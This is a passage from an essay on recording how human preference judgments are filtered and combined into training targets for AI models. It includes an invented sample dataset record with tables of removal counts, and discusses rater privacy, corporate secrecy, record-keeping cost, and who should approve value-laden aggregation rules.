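Repeating runs with different seeds shows how much results vary by chance. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.63 points (√(2/5)), so differences below about 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. In the toxicity study by Ali and colleagues, the treatments also changed the amount of data. Using equal numbers of pairs avoids this problem.

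In psychology, the combinations of choices are usually different ways to answer one factual question. Some choices here are also factual, such as the assumed rate of misclicks. But choosing between majority votes and vote shares can mean deciding whose views should count, and averaging over the two would not settle that. If the choice affects the trained model, someone has to make it openly.

### A sample record

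Here is a short record for an invented dataset of 10,000 pairs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | 200 people, five per pair, 250 judgments each |
| Role of raters | On facts, evidence about what is true; otherwise, evidence about what users prefer |
| Instructions | Version 3, attached in full |
| Answer options | −3 to +3, with 0 for "equally good" |
| Step 1 | Remove raters who failed two or more of ten attention checks (4 people) |
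| Step 2 | Remove pairs whose prompt was cut off |
| Step 3 | Send factual pairs to a fact-checker if anyone gave a 3 against the majority; remove those the checker can't settle |
| Step 4 | On facts, use the checker's decision or else the majority vote; on other topics, use the vote share, with 0 as half a win for each side |
| Draws | Target of 0.5, never a random winner |
| Strength | Used only in step 3, because raters may use the scale differently |
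| Assumed error rate | 0, because steps 1 and 3 deal with errors directly |
| Approval | Facts: head of data quality. Style: product lead. Values: outside panel, one member dissenting |

The next table shows what happened to the pairs, and what three other choices would have done to the 9,520 that remained.

| | Facts | Style | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
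| Removed in step 2 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Removed in step 3 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Kept | 3,600 | 3,940 | 1,980 | 9,520 |
| Target above 0.5 | 1,780 | 1,850 | 900 | 4,530 |
| Target below 0.5 | 1,760 | 1,830 | 910 | 4,500 |
| Target of exactly 0.5 | 60 | 260 | 170 | 490 |
| Would vanish if draws were dropped | 60 | 260 | 170 | 490 |
| Would flip if strength were a weight | 40 | 130 | 140 | 310 |
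| Would vanish under a unanimity filter | 900 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 5,100 |

The fact-checker reviewed 700 pairs, could not settle 280, and overruled the majority on 150 of the other 420. The last table shows the number of judgments by rater age.

| | Under 45 | 45 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Removed with the four raters | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Removed with discarded pairs | 1,400 | 950 | 2,350 |
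| Kept | 28,100 | 18,550 | 46,650 |

This record shows that the filters removed 10% of the factual pairs but only 1% of those about values, and slightly more of the older raters' judgments (7.3%) than of the younger raters' (6.3%). Weighting by strength would flip 7% of the labels on values but about 1% of those on facts, so that choice deserves the most scrutiny for pairs about values. The five-rater example would have a target of 0.70 if it were a question of style, but would go to the fact-checker if it were a question of fact, because of the −3.

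### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Rater privacy is the most serious objection. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection when the file also contains each person's age, ethnicity, written comments and hundreds of opinions. Two genders, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 200 combinations, so a pool of 200 raters has an average of one person per combination. Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing such details can make annotators identifiable. Their format also includes a question about whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

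Developers can reduce the risk of identifying raters by sorting them into broad groups, keeping background information in a separate file and leaving out comments that reveal who wrote them. They can publish removal counts for each group without linking individual judgments to it. For sensitive topics, it may be better to let approved researchers work with the judgments under an agreement than to publish them. Raters should know about any release before they start. If some of them withdraw later, the developer should issue a new version with updated counts.

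Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Good prompts and detailed instructions are expensive to produce, and instructions about dangerous requests could help people get around a model's safeguards. These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the rule for combining ratings or the number of pairs a filter removed. Both take only a few lines to report and are of little use to a competitor without the data. Nvidia has published such rules for its HelpSteer datasets.

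Wan and colleagues argue that companies' own choices explain much of the difference in openness, since IBM satisfied every indicator on data, computing power and other inputs while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. IBM's result shows that disclosure is possible, but disclosure might hurt the leading labs more than it hurt IBM, which mostly sells to businesses. Wan and colleagues also note that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little about their data. A company that can't publish something could still say what it is withholding and why, and let an outside auditor rebuild the training targets.

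The burden of keeping these records is a weaker objection. A file of 50,000 judgments is small, and the program that processes them can record the counts and the order of steps automatically. Gebru and colleagues did not want datasheets to be automatic, because filling them in makes people think about what they are doing. For preference data, it seems sensible to have software produce the numbers and people write the reasons.

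The last worry is that nobody will read the records, which is probably true of most long forms. Answers like the one from *MultiBench* also give readers little reason to try. But researchers do use individual judgments when they can get them. The MultiPref results from Zhang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues all required individual judgments, not just majority labels.

Software may do some of the reading too. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent built on Claude 4 that searched company documents for disclosures. For each of six companies, it found relevant information the human team had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators. It did worst on indicators about data and other inputs, where it added information on at most one indicator per company and missed up to eight. Newer models would probably do better, but a record that a program can run would make such searching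 unnecessary.

### Who should approve the value judgments

The person who writes the processing script often makes these decisions, perhaps without noticing. An engineer is the right person to choose a file format or the number of seeds, but programming skill gives nobody special standing to decide whether the judgments of 40% of raters should affect how a model talks about religion.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, such as accuracy, style and offensiveness, and handling each differently. Different people can also approve the rules for each dimension. A company's product team can decide on tone, and people with relevant expertise should approve the rules for factual questions. For offensiveness, the developer needs someone who can judge whether the raters reflect the community in question. Political controversies are best left to a representative outside panel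 whose decisions are binding.

A panel is slow, and a small developer may not be able to afford one. The developer can still name the person who decided and publish the reason. That is better than presenting the result as what "raters preferred", which hides the developer's own part in the decision.

The people who approve a rule for turning judgments into targets need to see its effects as well as its formula. A briefing might show them 20 disputed pairs with the target each pair would get under two or three rules, along with how many labels would be reversed or dropped. They should decide before anyone compares benchmark scores, or they are likely to choose the rule with the best score whatever its merits. If the decision later changes, the record should keep the old version and the reason for the change.

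When qualities are handled separately, someone must still decide how much accuracy counts against tone, or helpfulness against the risk of offense, because a single model has to combine the results. Coyne points out that training on a single overall preference also sets such weights, but implicitly, so someone needs to approve them under either approach.
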